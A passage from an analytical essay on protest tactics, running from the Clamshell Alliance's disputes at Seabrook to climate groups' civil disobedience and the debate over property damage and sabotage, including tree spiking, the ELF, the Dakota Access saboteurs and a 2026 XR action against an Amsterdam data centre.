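A congress in January 1979 considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March more than 150 members met in Worcester, Massachusetts, for a weekend of "reconciliatory healing". They debated whether a large majority should be able to overrule objectors when discussion was hopelessly deadlocked. The proposed threshold was initially 80%. After hours of talk, the facilitator asked whether there was consensus on 90%, someone shouted "Yes!", and people cheered and hugged.

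The relief lasted until June, when a task force proposed an occupation in which people would cut the fences and wear helmets and gas masks. Both sides quoted the same line of the founding statement, which allowed site occupations and "other means which put life before property".

Supporters of cutting thought that a fence did not deserve protection if the reactors might kill people, and that nobody could occupy a site without getting in. Some also thought that destroying property was necessary to challenge the greater destruction caused by nuclear power. The Harvard Crimson's *STOP Seabrook Oct 6* (1979), an unsigned appeal for the occupation, made their case on the grounds that earlier protests had educated the public but had not stopped construction, which was continuing in three shifts a day. "Success this time means closing down Seabrook forever," it said, and it promised that occupiers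 would not retaliate against police violence.

Opponents also fell into two camps. Some objected on moral grounds. "Cutting a fence is an act of violence," a Boston organiser had told Perkins in 1977. Others had no moral objection to damaging property but expected the Alliance to lose its credibility and local support if it did so. The second argument seems stronger. Mending a fence costs little, and it's hard to see who is hurt when someone cuts it. But a crowd that arrives in gas masks, breaks in and resists removal gives the police a reason to use force and neighbours a reason to withhold their support.

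Neither side had the votes to settle the matter. The Alliance agreed to endorse the occupation if a separate organisation ran it, and the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which made decisions by a 75% majority, formed soon afterwards. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Antinuclear coalition set for fresh assault on Seabrook*, Coalition member Jamie Factor said that people who commit civil disobedience show that they care enough to go to jail. Coalition members cared as much, she said, but wanted to avoid jail because "that's not going to help us stop the plant". King had seen going to jail willingly as part of the appeal to the community's conscience, whereas Factor saw it as time that members could not spend at the fence.

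The Coalition's first attempt, on 6 October 1979, drew 2,000 to 3,000 people. About 400 police officers, who had removed their badges, met them with water cannon, tear gas and clubs. Downey says the police kept the crowd out, while the Alliance's own history says about 2,000 people pulled down fences and got in before the police drove them off. According to Downey, the police made no arrests, so protesters were not held in armories again. In May 1980 about 1,800 people tried again, and 900 police officers easily repelled them.

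The violence shocked many first-time participants, some of whom wanted to go back to civil disobedience. NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, by a former Alliance staff member, says that this time the public viewed the state's conduct more favourably than the protesters'. He adds that the new governor, Hugh Gallen, was a centrist, whereas Thomson's hard line had helped the earlier protests succeed.

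Between those two defeats the Alliance, which by then had few members left, moved towards the Coalition's position. At a meeting in January 1980 its members agreed to support any protest that did not involve "violence against people", as The Harvard Crimson reported, and many took this as approval of the tactics used in October. Less than three years earlier, the Alliance had forbidden occupiers to damage company property.

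### Was it the fence or the rules?

Both groups faded within about two years, although some Clamshell activists carried on through the 1980s. In an essay for Monthly Review, the historian Barbara Epstein blames their decline largely on their insistence on consensus and their reluctance to admit that they had leaders. She also thinks the protests in each campaign stopped growing once everyone willing to go to jail over the issue had joined, and it became clear that civil disobedience alone could not defeat the industry.

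The consensus rules probably contributed to the split, but they don't seem to explain it fully. They gave Rath an opening in 1978 and made the committee's emergency decision look like a coup. However, the Alliance relaxed them in March 1979 and still split in June. A simple majority could have settled the vote over the fence, though the losers would probably have walked out, as the dissidents did anyway. The Coalition had an easier voting rule and no objection to cutting fences, and it also collapsed.

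Downey thinks the two disputes had the same origin. Members wanted the Alliance to defeat the nuclear industry and also to be its opposite, a community in which nobody dominated anyone else. Consensus and nonviolence served both aims in 1977, when the site was open and the governor overreacted. Once the company had built its fence and the police had stopped making mass arrests, members had to choose between them. The rules made that choice slower and more bitter, but neither faction had a tactic that could have stopped construction. When protests revived in 1989, more than 1,000 people used ladders to climb the fence, but the plant still opened the next year.

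### Wyhl, Malville and Lemóniz

Wyhl, a village in south-west Germany, encouraged both factions at Seabrook. In February 1975, after police had cleared a smaller occupation by local people, 28,000 protesters forced their way back onto the site of a planned reactor and set up a camp that lasted for months. The utility never built the plant. Wyhl supports the militants' case that occupiers sometimes have to push their way in, but it also supports the moderates, because local farmers and winegrowers were part of the occupation from the start. The occupation gave opponents time to fight the plant in court, and a judge suspended the building permit in 1977. A higher court restored it in 1982, but the state government then shelved the plant, saying the region did not yet need the electricity.

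On 31 July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched towards the site of the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, in south-east France. The reactor was designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it used. A police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a young teacher, and about a hundred other demonstrators were hurt. The interior minister blamed about a thousand "troublemakers". Wasserman also blamed radicals who had attacked the police, which infuriated the staff of Fifth Estate.

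In January 1982 saboteurs fired rockets at the unfinished Superphénix reactor building, doing little damage and hurting no one. Chaïm Nissim, who had since served as a Green member of Geneva's cantonal parliament, admitted in 2003 that he had taken part. Superphénix began producing electricity in 1986, but leaks, other faults and licensing disputes kept it shut for much of the next decade. In 1997 a new French government that included the Greens announced that it would close the reactor permanently. The march and the rockets may have kept the project notorious, but the reactor's poor record and the election explain its closure much better.

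The Lemóniz nuclear plant, on the Basque coast of Spain, is the hardest case for the view that violence always fails. It had already faced huge peaceful demonstrations when ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, began attacking it in 1977. ETA's bombs killed three workers there in 1978 and 1979. The group kidnapped and murdered the chief engineer, José María Ryan, in 1981, and shot dead his successor, Ángel Pascual, the next year. Work stopped, and the plant never opened, although its first reactor was almost complete.

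Ryan's murder brought large crowds into Basque streets to protest against ETA, so the killings did not win public sympathy. If they helped stop the plant, they did so by making it too dangerous to build. Spain's Socialist government included Lemóniz in a wider moratorium in 1984, along with reactors that ETA had never attacked, because the country had planned more nuclear capacity than it needed and the utilities were deep in debt. The moratorium might have stopped Lemóniz even without the killings. But the company had strong reasons to finish a reactor that close to completion, so the murders probably made some difference.

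### What happened at Seabrook

The Seabrook plant did open, but eleven years late and with only one of its two planned reactors. The company first expected the pair to cost about $970 million. It abandoned one after spending $900 million on it, and filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. The other went into commercial operation in August 1990, at a cost of $6.2 billion.

Protesters on the site caused little of this. Bove cited a RAND study that found the real cost of building nuclear plants was doubling every six years or less because of recurring design failures, and protesters had never occupied most of those plants. American utilities had begun to cancel reactors in the mid-1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, then frightened investors and regulators as well as the public.

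Opponents did more measurable damage through ordinary politics. The company had been charging customers for the plant years before it could generate power. Campaigners made those charges the main issue of the 1978 election for governor. Thomson lost to Gallen, and the state banned the charges. The ban cut the company's income just as its costs were climbing. Later, doubts about whether the crowded beaches nearby could be evacuated in an accident delayed the operating licence.

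The former staff member who wrote NH Radical History's account thinks the occupations mattered indirectly, because they had made so many people aware of nuclear power's dangers by 1979 that politicians and investors turned against the industry after Three Mile Island. That is plausible, since the 1977 arrests made Seabrook a national story and inspired dozens of new groups. But a veteran of the campaign would want to believe this, and we can't know how politicians and investors would have reacted to the accident without the Clamshell Alliance.

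## Why did climate groups take up civil disobedience, and why did some give it up?

The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded in 1892, was known for lobbying, lawsuits and election campaigns. In January 2013 its board agreed to take part in civil disobedience for the first time, against Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline for oil from the Canadian tar sands. Over the next twelve years two British groups, Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, went much further by using mass disruption, then announced that they were giving it up. Just Stop Oil has since resumed it.

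### The Sierra Club's exception

Michael Brune, the Sierra Club's executive director, justified civil disobedience mainly by arguing that time was short. He pointed to 2012's drought, wildfires and Superstorm Sandy (Sierra Club, 2013). The club had helped stop more than 170 coal plants by lawful means, but he thought such victories were coming too slowly. He could also direct the protest at President Obama, who had just begun his second term and could reject the Keystone XL pipeline on his own authority. Most climate campaigners have no single person who can grant what they want.

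Members had been asking for the change for years. In an interview with Grist, reprinted as *Civil Disobedience Needed Against Keystone XL Pipeline* (2013), Brune said that delegates from around the country had voted to ask the board for permission, after many earlier attempts had failed. He did not expect to lose access to policymakers, because the club had millions of supporters and a long record of pragmatism. He wouldn't say where the protest would be, because revealing the location would probably prevent the club from carrying it out, a problem the Committee of 100 had already faced at Wethersfield.

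The Sierra Club's board authorised a single protest. Brune thought civil disobedience worked only as a last resort or if people saw it as extraordinary, he explained in Mother Jones' *Sierra Club Turns to Civil Disobedience to Stop Keystone Pipeline* (2013). On 13 February police arrested 48 people outside the White House, including Brune, the civil rights leader Julian Bond and the NASA climate scientist James Hansen, according to Democracy Now! Some had handcuffed themselves to the fence. ABC News' *Sierra Club President Arrested During Keystone XL Protest* (2013) reported that the club's president, Allison Chin, called the protest "a one-time event" and said the board had suspended its policy against civil disobedience for the first time in 120 years.

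The explicit ban was probably much more recent than that. The club had long promised to use "all lawful means", but the recorded history of its rule on civil disobedience starts with a board resolution in November 1992. Brune knew only that the ban was decades old.

The board made a second exception a few years later, over voting rights, and changed the rule in February 2017. The promise about lawful means is still in the bylaws, but the Sierra Club (2024) publishes them with a note that the board interprets it as permitting "limited non-violent civil disobedience". The board probably would not have loosened the rule if it thought the first arrests had done the club much harm.

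The Sierra Club kept tight control over its use of civil disobedience, however. Under its *Policy and Application Process Relating to Non-Violent Civil Disobedience* (2017), only a few bodies within the club can apply to hold a protest, normally 45 days ahead, and the board votes on each application. The club will not consider any plan that involves property damage or a risk of physical harm. Participants must be adults, train in nonviolence and in calming confrontations, and expect to pay their own fines. Applicants must also report whether partner groups are equally committed to avoiding violence and property destruction. In August 2018 the club joined a sit-in under the new rule in Bemidji, Minnesota, against another tar sands pipeline, Line 3. Loren Blackford, who risked arrest there, wrote in the club's *Civilly Disobedient; Morally Imperative* (2018) that it would continue to use civil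 disobedience "very rarely".

### Scientists who risk arrest

Hansen stood out among the people arrested at the White House because he was a climate scientist. Climate scientists disagree about whether colleagues who break the law damage trust in their science. Some think scientists have influence because the public believes their results don't depend on their politics. They worry that if a scientist is arrested, people may suspect her of choosing her results to suit her cause, and may trust her colleagues less too. Others reply that people also watch how experts behave. If a scientist says that civilisation is in danger and then goes back to her desk, listeners may conclude that she doesn't mean it.

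Accepting arrest may show that a scientist is sincere, as Rawls thought it did for any protester. But Hansen's critics mostly doubted that he was right, and accepting arrest doesn't show that he was. The risk to a scientist's credibility probably also depends on what the protesters demand. Climate scientists can show roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but they have no special authority on prices, railways and other countries' choices, which also affect whether stopping one pipeline would keep oil in the ground.

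### Extinction Rebellion's principles

Extinction Rebellion (XR), founded in Britain in 2018, began with civil disobedience, the tactic the Sierra Club had been most reluctant to use. Its founders thought that decades of marches and petitions had failed. They expected the government to respond if thousands of ordinary people broke the law peacefully and let the police arrest them, because the arrests would attract attention, show that the protesters were serious and strain the police and courts. The strategy was similar to the Committee of 100's plan to fill the jails. XR wanted the government to declare an emergency, cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, and create a citizens' assembly and follow its decisions.

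At first XR recruited well. Many who joined its two big London protests in 2019 had little experience of protest, although most were highly educated and middle-class. By October XR counted more than 3,000 arrests.

XR has ten principles and values, including nonviolence, learning from mistakes, avoiding blaming individuals, and decentralisation. People who wanted to take action went to a training session and formed affinity groups of about 10 to 15. One activist told Dazed that a group was then "basically free to do whatever" it wanted, provided it kept to the principles. The Clamshell Alliance had also used affinity groups, but there one determined objector could block a proposal, whereas in XR even a large majority had no formal way to stop a small group.

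### The train at Canning Town

On 17 October 2019, near the end of two weeks of protest in London, Extinction Rebellion members climbed onto trains at Stratford, Canning Town and Shadwell stations during the morning rush hour. At Canning Town, commuters pulled two of them off the roof of a train, and a fight broke out on the platform.

The planners had announced the action two days earlier, and most members who expressed an opinion opposed it. Of 3,754 XR activists polled on the messaging app Telegram, 73% opposed going ahead in any circumstances, according to Left Foot Forward (2019). A meeting of about 1,500 people in Trafalgar Square also strongly opposed it. Members objected to the target because the trains were electric public transport in a poor part of London, carrying people to work.

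Extinction Rebellion UK said in *Today's tube action* (2019) that the planners were "a very small group" outside its national decision-making bodies. A team that supported members willing to go to prison had passed on the objections, and some of the planners had pulled out, but the rest carried on. The group called its way of organising "post-consensus" and conceded that very few of its members had wanted the action. It had begun vetting proposals for national actions after two earlier rows, but the vetting didn't apply to these planners because they were working at the grassroots.

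Some members did not believe this account. In an online discussion, *What have you learned from the Canning Town action?* (2019), one alleged that organisers had only pretended that independent affinity groups were responsible, so that they could ignore the majority. The allegation is unproven, but an organisation that lets anyone use its name will have trouble showing that it did not approve of what people do under that name.

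In its first response, *Statement on today's Tube action*, Extinction Rebellion UK regretted the violence and invited the commuters to talk. It stressed that the protesters included a grandfather, a vicar and a former GP, and that they had acted within its principles. Its second statement apologised to commuters and promised to review how the group handled objections, but also praised the protesters' courage and announced no penalty for them. XR's rules seem to have given it no grounds to punish them, because the code covered violence and they had planned none. The code neither required members to listen to one another nor protected the public from a badly chosen target. The wider membership did have some influence, because activists cancelled a planned shutdown of Gatwick airport after the reaction to the train protest.

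The protesters' respectable backgrounds did not win over the public. YouGov found that 60% of Britons had more sympathy with the commuters. Support for XR's actions was 37% in the first week of October and 36% in the second, and just over half the country already opposed the protests. These figures may largely predate the incident, so we can't tell from them whether it did lasting harm.

### "We Quit"

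On New Year's Eve 2022, XR's British branch posted a statement headed *WE QUIT*. The branch said it would "temporarily shift away from public disruption as a primary tactic" and put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". It still thought disruption had raised the alarm, but said emissions were rising and very little had changed. It also complained that the government was criminalising protest. CNN (2023) reported that the group hoped to attract people its earlier tactics had alienated.

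XR's original plan needed very large numbers of people, but it asked for a sacrifice that most sympathisers would not make. Barbara Epstein saw the same limit in the American anti-nuclear campaigns. An activist with twenty years' experience gave a more general explanation in a Conversation article. He was not surprised by the change, because movements of this kind rarely last more than a few years.

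XR invited 100,000 people to the Houses of Parliament from 21 April 2023 for a protest it called the Big One. Organisers compared it to the crowds that preceded the fall of the Berlin Wall and Ukraine's Orange Revolution, according to The New York Review of Books. Thousands came over four days, and the protest was lawful and calm. The government did not give in to XR's demands. That is a poor result for the new approach, but XR hadn't won the 2025 target or a binding citizens' assembly through the mass arrests of 2019 either.

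Germany's Last Generation later made a similar change. Its members had been notorious since 2022 for gluing themselves to busy roads, although their demands included modest measures such as a motorway speed limit and cheap public transport. In early 2024 the group said it would stop gluing people to roads and hold larger "disobedient assemblies" instead. Like XR, it wanted a form of protest that more people would join, but it did not promise to stay within the law.

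### Just Stop Oil's claim of victory

Just Stop Oil grew out of XR and other climate groups in February 2022, so British activists who still wanted to cause disruption could join it when XR stopped. Its one demand, that the government stop issuing licences and consents for new fossil fuel projects in the UK, was easier to grant than XR's three. (A licence gives a company rights over an area, but the company needs a separate consent to develop a field and produce from it.) Supporters blocked roads, climbed gantries over the M25 motorway around London, marched slowly through traffic and interrupted sporting events. The group counted more than 3,000 arrests and more than 100 people imprisoned.

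Labour won the 2024 election after promising in its manifesto not to issue new licences for oil and gas exploration in the North Sea. On 27 March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced it was "hanging up the hi vis", the orange vests its supporters wore. It said its first demand was now government policy, making it "one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history", according to The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025). It held a final march in London on 26 April.

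The timing fits the group's claim, but there are other explanations for Labour's promise. The argument against new fields was much older than Just Stop Oil. In 2013 Brune was already citing the International Energy Agency in support of leaving at least two-thirds of fossil fuel reserves in the ground. By 2022 people who had nothing to do with the roadblocks were making the argument too. Miatta Fahnbulleh, who later became Labour's energy secretary, wrote that year that limiting warming to 1.5C left no room for new oil or gas fields, and that banks knew this. The promise was also fairly easy for Labour to make, because North Sea production had been falling for two decades and existing fields could keep operating. Just Stop Oil may have made licences a more prominent issue, but it is unlikely to deserve all the credit for the promise.

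The group nevertheless claimed all the credit. It said it had kept 4.4 billion barrels of oil and gas in the ground, and that this made it 3,780 times as effective per pound as the best carbon offsets. These figures are right only if companies would otherwise have extracted every barrel, no later government reverses the policy, and no one else helped bring it about.

Victory doesn't fully explain why the group stopped, either, because it had since demanded an end to the extraction and burning of fossil fuels by 2030 and had not won that. In the same announcement, quoted by The London Economic, it said that "nothing short of a revolution" would protect people and that it needed a different approach. The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped* mentions the thousands of arrests and a "state crackdown on protest". By then, courts had given five of its supporters, including co-founder Roger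 Hallam, the longest sentences for nonviolent protest in British history. With so many members in prison or awaiting trial, the group had good reason to stop, and the manifesto allowed it to do so without admitting defeat.

### Back on the road

The victory was limited because Labour had promised only to stop issuing new licences, not to refuse consent for fields that were already licensed. These included Rosebank and Jackdaw, two large undeveloped fields in the North Sea. When an earlier government consented to Jackdaw in 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters sprayed red paint on the Treasury. Litigation later held up both fields. In early 2025 a court ruled their consents unlawful because ministers had to consider the projects' full environmental effects. Just Stop Oil celebrated the ruling as a win for the climate movement, although it came from lawful advocacy rather than civil disobedience.

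The ruling sent the decision back to ministers. Just Stop Oil returned when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, suggested that he might approve more drilling. On 2 September 2026, during his first Prime Minister's Questions, about 60 people blocked the road outside Parliament, some apparently glued to it. Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months* reports that they left a lane clear for emergency vehicles. Police arrested 62 people, according to Socialist Worker's *Just Stop Oil returns, data centre campaign hots up* (2026). The group now wanted the government to reject all further oil and gas developments and back an international treaty to phase out fossil fuels.

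On 21 October Fahnbulleh approved production at the Jackdaw gas field. Novara Media's *Burnham Approves New North Sea Gas Drilling in 'Act of Climate Vandalism'* (2026) recalled that four years earlier she had written that there was no room for new fields. Because Jackdaw already had a licence, ministers could still say they were keeping the manifesto promise. Some of the gas that campaigners thought they had kept in the ground could be on sale by the end of the month, according to EconoTimes' *UK Approves Jackdaw Gas Output, Leaves Rosebank Consent Unresolved* (2026).

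The older protests are still working their way through the courts. In September 2026 a judge gave suspended sentences to two Just Stop Oil supporters who had sprayed paint on an Oxford library building in 2023, according to Just Stop Oil (2026). Five XR members accused of breaking windows at a newspaper publisher's offices were due to stand trial in November 2026, about four and a half years after the event. XR itself now puts some of its effort into lawful protest, such as the December march against AI. The civil liberties group Liberty blames new protest laws for the general quiet, as Mortimer (2026) reported in *Where Are the Climate Protests?*

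When ministers approved the Jackdaw field, they left the decision on Rosebank open. The campaign against Rosebank has mostly used older methods. In October, Greenpeace, Christian Climate Action and others demonstrated outside the energy department, some dressed as visions of heaven and hell. *Andy 'must cap oil'* (Montague, 2026) reports that by that time more than 80 members of the British and Scottish parliaments, many of them from Labour, had pledged to oppose the field.

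## How have climate activists argued over damaging property?

Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil mostly stopped traffic and left the fossil fuel industry's machinery alone. The best-known argument for going further is in Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, published in 2021. Malm is a Swedish academic who has written about the history of fossil fuels, and despite its title his book contains no instructions. Its argument has three premises:

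1. The movements that ended slavery, won votes for women and brought down apartheid all had militant wings, and would have achieved less without them.
2. Peaceful climate protest has not cut emissions nearly fast enough, and companies are still building equipment that will burn fuel for decades.
3. Damaging a machine is morally different from hurting a person.

He concludes that some activists should disable or destroy things that emit carbon dioxide, starting with new projects and the luxuries of the rich, while taking care not to hurt anyone. He wants mass protest to continue. He hopes saboteurs will make investors nervous and push governments to close down the industry, which he doesn't expect saboteurs to do by themselves.

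### Does the history support him?

Malm is right that these movements had militant wings, but showing that the militants helped is much harder. British suffragettes smashed windows and burned empty buildings before the First World War. In March 1912, weeks after a mass window-smashing in London, a bill to give some women the vote failed by 14 votes, and some MPs cited the damage as a reason to oppose it. Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30 in 1918, more than three years after the militants called off their campaign. Historians still disagree about whether the militants sped up or delayed women's suffrage.

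Malm also picked movements that won. A fair test would include groups that used sabotage and lost, and groups that used it but whose side won for other reasons, such as those who fired rockets at the Superphénix reactor.

Other critics expect the public to turn against saboteurs and then against climate campaigners in general. Malm replies that frightened governments may prefer to bargain with the moderates, which is known as the radical flank effect. The studies that Delmas cited are mixed, so he can't assume this. Reform and Revolution's *A Review of Andreas Malm’s Book How to Blow up a Pipeline* criticizes him from the left, calling eco-sabotage an elitist strategy and accusing him of lacking faith in working people. This objection has some force, because sabotage needs secrecy and few participants, so most supporters can only watch. But Malm wants saboteurs alongside a mass movement,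 and the objection defeats his argument only if they would drive people out of that movement.

Malm's second premise is easier to accept, because global emissions from fossil fuels are higher than when the climate movement began. But that doesn't mean sabotage would do better. Lawful campaigners have won some large victories, including the coal plants that the Sierra Club helped to stop. A company can usually repair a damaged machine and carry on. Malm therefore needs a further premise, that saboteurs could do enough damage to change what investors or governments decide, and this seems to me the weakest part of his case.

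Few critics dispute the third premise as stated. Malm calls property damage a form of violence, which the Plowshares activists denied, but he thinks it far less serious than harming people because a machine can't suffer. He makes an exception for things people need to survive, such as a village's water supply. The dispute is mainly about accidents. In 2007 Malm belonged to a group that deflated the tyres of SUVs in Stockholm. *Sabotage Can Be Done Softly* (Stern, 2021) describes a morning when about sixty owners in an affluent district found leaflets telling them not to take it personally and that they would be fine, since the city had good public transport. This was a very mild form of sabotage, but the activists couldn't know whether one of those owners would need to drive someone to hospital.

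### Judi Bari and the spiked trees

American environmentalists had already argued over this kind of risk. Earth First!, founded in 1980 by wilderness campaigners who thought the big environmental groups compromised too much, openly admired sabotage. Its most notorious tactic was tree spiking, hiding metal in trees that a company planned to cut down. The spikers usually announced what they had done, relying on the warning to deter the company from cutting the trees and to protect the workers.

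On 8 May 1987 a saw at a Louisiana-Pacific mill in Cloverdale, California, hit metal in a log and broke apart. Part of the blade smashed the jaw of George Alexander, a 23-year-old worker, and knocked out many of his teeth. Nobody had warned the mill. The police never charged anyone, and no good evidence connects Earth First! to the log, but the industry blamed environmentalists. Dave Foreman, the group's best-known founder, called the injury unfortunate but said he was more concerned about old forests and their wildlife, and that nobody was forcing people to cut the trees. Alexander opposed both tree spiking and clear-cutting. He also blamed the company, saying he had complained about the condition of the saw.

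Judi Bari, a carpenter and former union organiser, joined Earth First! in northern California the following year. She wanted timber workers as allies, because she thought the companies were using up the forests and would then abandon the mill towns. In March 1990, at a conference in Oregon, a sawmill worker named Gene Lawhorn told her that she would have to renounce tree spiking if she was serious about that alliance. She did so immediately. In April, her group and others in northern California and southern Oregon formally renounced the tactic.

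Bari reasoned partly that workers were unlikely to join people whose tactics might maim them. She also came to think that activists who spiked trees had misjudged the companies. Spiking could save a tree only if the owners cared enough about their saws and employees to leave it standing, but she believed they would happily send a spiked log through the mill and would welcome the publicity if someone got hurt. If she was right, warning the companies didn't protect workers, because managers could ignore the warning.

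Her more immediate reason was that she needed a nonviolence code the loggers would believe. She was planning Redwood Summer, a season of mass civil disobedience modelled on the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi, and was about to invite thousands of inexperienced students into towns full of angry loggers.

Bari did not oppose all sabotage. The April statement defended damage to equipment as an old tradition among industrial workers, provided it did not endanger the people who ran the machines. The statement bound only the groups that issued it. Foreman left Earth First! later that year, unhappy with its shift towards left-wing politics.

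On 24 May 1990, after the renunciation, a bomb exploded in Bari's car and left her disabled. The police arrested her on suspicion of transporting it, but prosecutors never brought charges. In 1994 she went further and urged Earth First! to stick to open civil disobedience and leave sabotage to a separate underground, as activists in Britain had already done.

### The Earth Liberation Front

That underground was the Earth Liberation Front (ELF), which people from Earth First! had started in Brighton in 1992. It had no leaders or membership list. Anyone could claim an action in its name by following three guidelines: do as much economic damage as possible to those who profited from destroying nature, tell the public why, and take every necessary precaution against harming people or other animals.

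The group kept to its third guideline in the sense that its fires killed no one. In October 1998 an ELF cell tried to stop the Vail ski resort in Colorado from expanding into forest that might have supported lynx. It burned buildings at the resort, causing about $12 million of damage. Local environmentalists, who had been fighting the expansion in court, condemned the fires, but investigators still questioned some of them. The resort soon reopened and went ahead with the expansion.

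Large environmental groups disowned the ELF partly because its arson endangered people. Arsonists may check that a building is empty, but they can't control how a fire spreads or what happens to the firefighters. The groups also risked losing members, donors and access to Congress at a time when their opponents were applying the label "eco-terrorism" to the whole movement. Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, members of Congress wrote to leading groups asking them to disavow the ELF. The Sierra Club already opposed such tactics and still ruled out even sit-ins.

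Secrecy also made mistakes more likely. In May 2001 an ELF cell burned down a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because it believed a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees. He said he was breeding them by conventional methods. The fire also destroyed his colleagues' work, including rare plants they were growing to restore a wild population. The Clamshell Alliance's long meetings had been frustrating, but they gave people a chance to point out this sort of error.

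Critics of sabotage also fear that it leads to attacks on people. After a fire at a government forestry laboratory in Pennsylvania in 2002, the ELF threatened in a message to take up guns where necessary, but no one acted on the threat. South Africa, one of Malm's own examples, is a more worrying precedent. The armed wing of the African National Congress began in 1961 with sabotage designed to avoid loss of life. In 1983 it set off a car bomb in Pretoria that killed 19 people. The comparison is imperfect because the South African government was far more violent than any that climate activists face in Europe or North America, but if Malm cites the militants' success, he also has to consider that their campaign escalated to killing people.

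### Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya

Reznicek and Montoya come closest to what Malm had in mind, and he praises them in his book. Both belonged to the Catholic Worker community in Des Moines, Iowa, which had long-standing ties to the Plowshares movement. A month before they began, five activists known as the Valve Turners warned pipeline operators, temporarily shut down pipelines in four states, and waited to be arrested. Reznicek and Montoya chose instead to do lasting damage and to avoid arrest long enough to do it again. They damaged construction machines on the night of the presidential election in November 2016 and parts of the Dakota Access pipeline itself the following spring.

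On 24 July 2017 they read out a confession in front of the state agency that had approved the pipeline, then started pulling letters off its sign until the police arrested them. They said they had tried everything else first, including public hearings, petitions for an environmental review, marches, a hunger strike and civil disobedience. They feared for the water that the pipeline crossed and for the climate that children would inherit. They said they had threatened no one's life. Oil was already flowing by July, so they could no longer hope to stop construction, and they wanted their confession to encourage others to act.

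Reznicek and Montoya fit Rawls's account of civil disobedience in trying the normal appeals first, but not in staying hidden for more than eight months. A Plowshares activist who waits beside a damaged warhead gives up the chance to damage another, whereas Reznicek and Montoya gave themselves up only when they had little left to gain from further sabotage. Even so, they exposed themselves to arrest, which the ELF's arsonists had tried hard to avoid, when the police had not identified them and might never have caught them.

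Catholic Workers and other religious radicals supported the two women who had damaged the pipeline. Some of the pipeline's other opponents, who had promised nonviolence to landowners and the public, distanced themselves from the women. After the sentencing, the women gained support from people who would not have damaged a pipeline themselves but objected to treating the two as terrorists.

Reznicek and Montoya each pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to damage an energy facility. In June 2021 a judge sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison. Montoya, who tried unsuccessfully to withdraw her plea, received six years in September 2022. The court also ordered them to pay about $3.2 million in restitution. In both cases the judge applied the terrorism enhancement, which sharply raises the recommended sentence for certain crimes meant to influence a government by intimidation or coercion.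 For Reznicek it raised the recommendation from between three and four years to more than seventeen. Her lawyers argued that the enhancement didn't apply because she had attacked a private company, but both women had said publicly that they acted because the government wouldn't listen, which probably weakened that argument. An appeals court upheld Reznicek's sentence in 2022 without deciding whether the enhancement applied, because the judge had said she would have imposed eight years regardless.

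The restitution is less than a thousandth of the pipeline's construction cost of about $3.8 billion. The two saboteurs were sentenced to a total of fourteen years in prison, and the oil still flowed. Malm could reply that many more saboteurs would frighten investors where two did not. But such long sentences are a good reason to doubt that many more people will come forward.

### Extinction Rebellion in Amsterdam

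In July 2026 the Dutch branch of Extinction Rebellion (XR) claimed responsibility for a night-time attack on a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, in which its members tried to weaken the concrete foundations and the steel inside them. Local media had reported that Microsoft would be the building's only tenant. The builder said that construction was unaffected and that it would seek charges, according to Human Events' *Dutch climate agitators attack future Microsoft data center with acid-filled water balloons* (2026), a hostile report by a conservative American outlet. In *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid*, Wilkins (2026) wrote that the physical effect was unknown and suggested that it might not matter, since XR often acts to get attention. XR's spokesperson, Martijn Dekker, gave a more practical aim when he called stopping the construction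 "a necessary step".

XR members had damaged property before. In 2022 six British doctors and nurses cracked windows at JP Morgan's offices in London. A court unanimously acquitted them of criminal damage, as Garden Court Chambers reported in *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn* (2026). The Amsterdam action was sabotage in the sense that Malm recommends, because weakening a foundation, if it works, stops a building, whereas cracking a bank's windows is mainly symbolic.

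The damage at the data centre is hard to reconcile with the group's own rules. In a 2025 plain-language guide to its principles, Extinction Rebellion NL expressed support for movements that damage buildings to protect themselves and nature, but said that XR does not do this itself. The guide allows minor damage when an action requires it, such as cutting a fence to get onto an airfield, but at the data centre the damage was the whole purpose.

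XR's quoted reasons are objections to the project itself. The group called data centres unnecessary and disastrous for the climate, and accused them of playing a part in what it described as Israel's genocide of the Palestinians. It also said the developer was exploiting a loophole in the Dutch ban on very large data centres, in an area already short of electricity. These reasons would support a lawsuit or a blockade just as well, and none of them explains why the limit on property damage shouldn't apply.

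A defender of the action could point out that the guide admits people disagree about what counts as nonviolent, and that it distinguishes a company's building from someone's home. Nobody was hurt, and the group announced what it had done, which gave the builder a chance to inspect the concrete before anyone relied on it. The warning reduced the danger, but tree spikers gave warnings too, and Bari's objection still applies: the workers' safety then depends on the company taking the warning seriously.

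The guide also requires XR's actions to be open and "above ground", with participants accepting arrest and punishment. Extinction Rebellion NL's *Getting started at Extinction Rebellion* similarly asks people to hold themselves accountable. XR did claim responsibility for the attack, whereas the British branch had distanced itself from the planners at Canning Town. But an organisation's claim is no substitute for the people responsible coming forward, as Reznicek and Montoya eventually did. Like the ELF, the Dutch branch also lets anyone who follows its principles act in its name, so it depends on its members to recognise when they have broken those principles.

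Activists returned to the site on 6 November, this time by day. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* that the climate and justice group Geef Tegengas organised the protest and that XR joined it. Some people stormed the site and climbed the cranes, and police used pepper spray. Microsoft said it respected peaceful protest but did not condone breaking the law or endangering people.

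## Why has biosecurity relied on persuasion from within?

The people who worry most about dangerous laboratory research often do similar research themselves. The biosecurity movement has had no well-known blockade or break-in like those at Seabrook or the Amsterdam data centre. Its members' most drastic step has been to stop their own experiments and ask colleagues to do the same.

### Scientists who paused their own work

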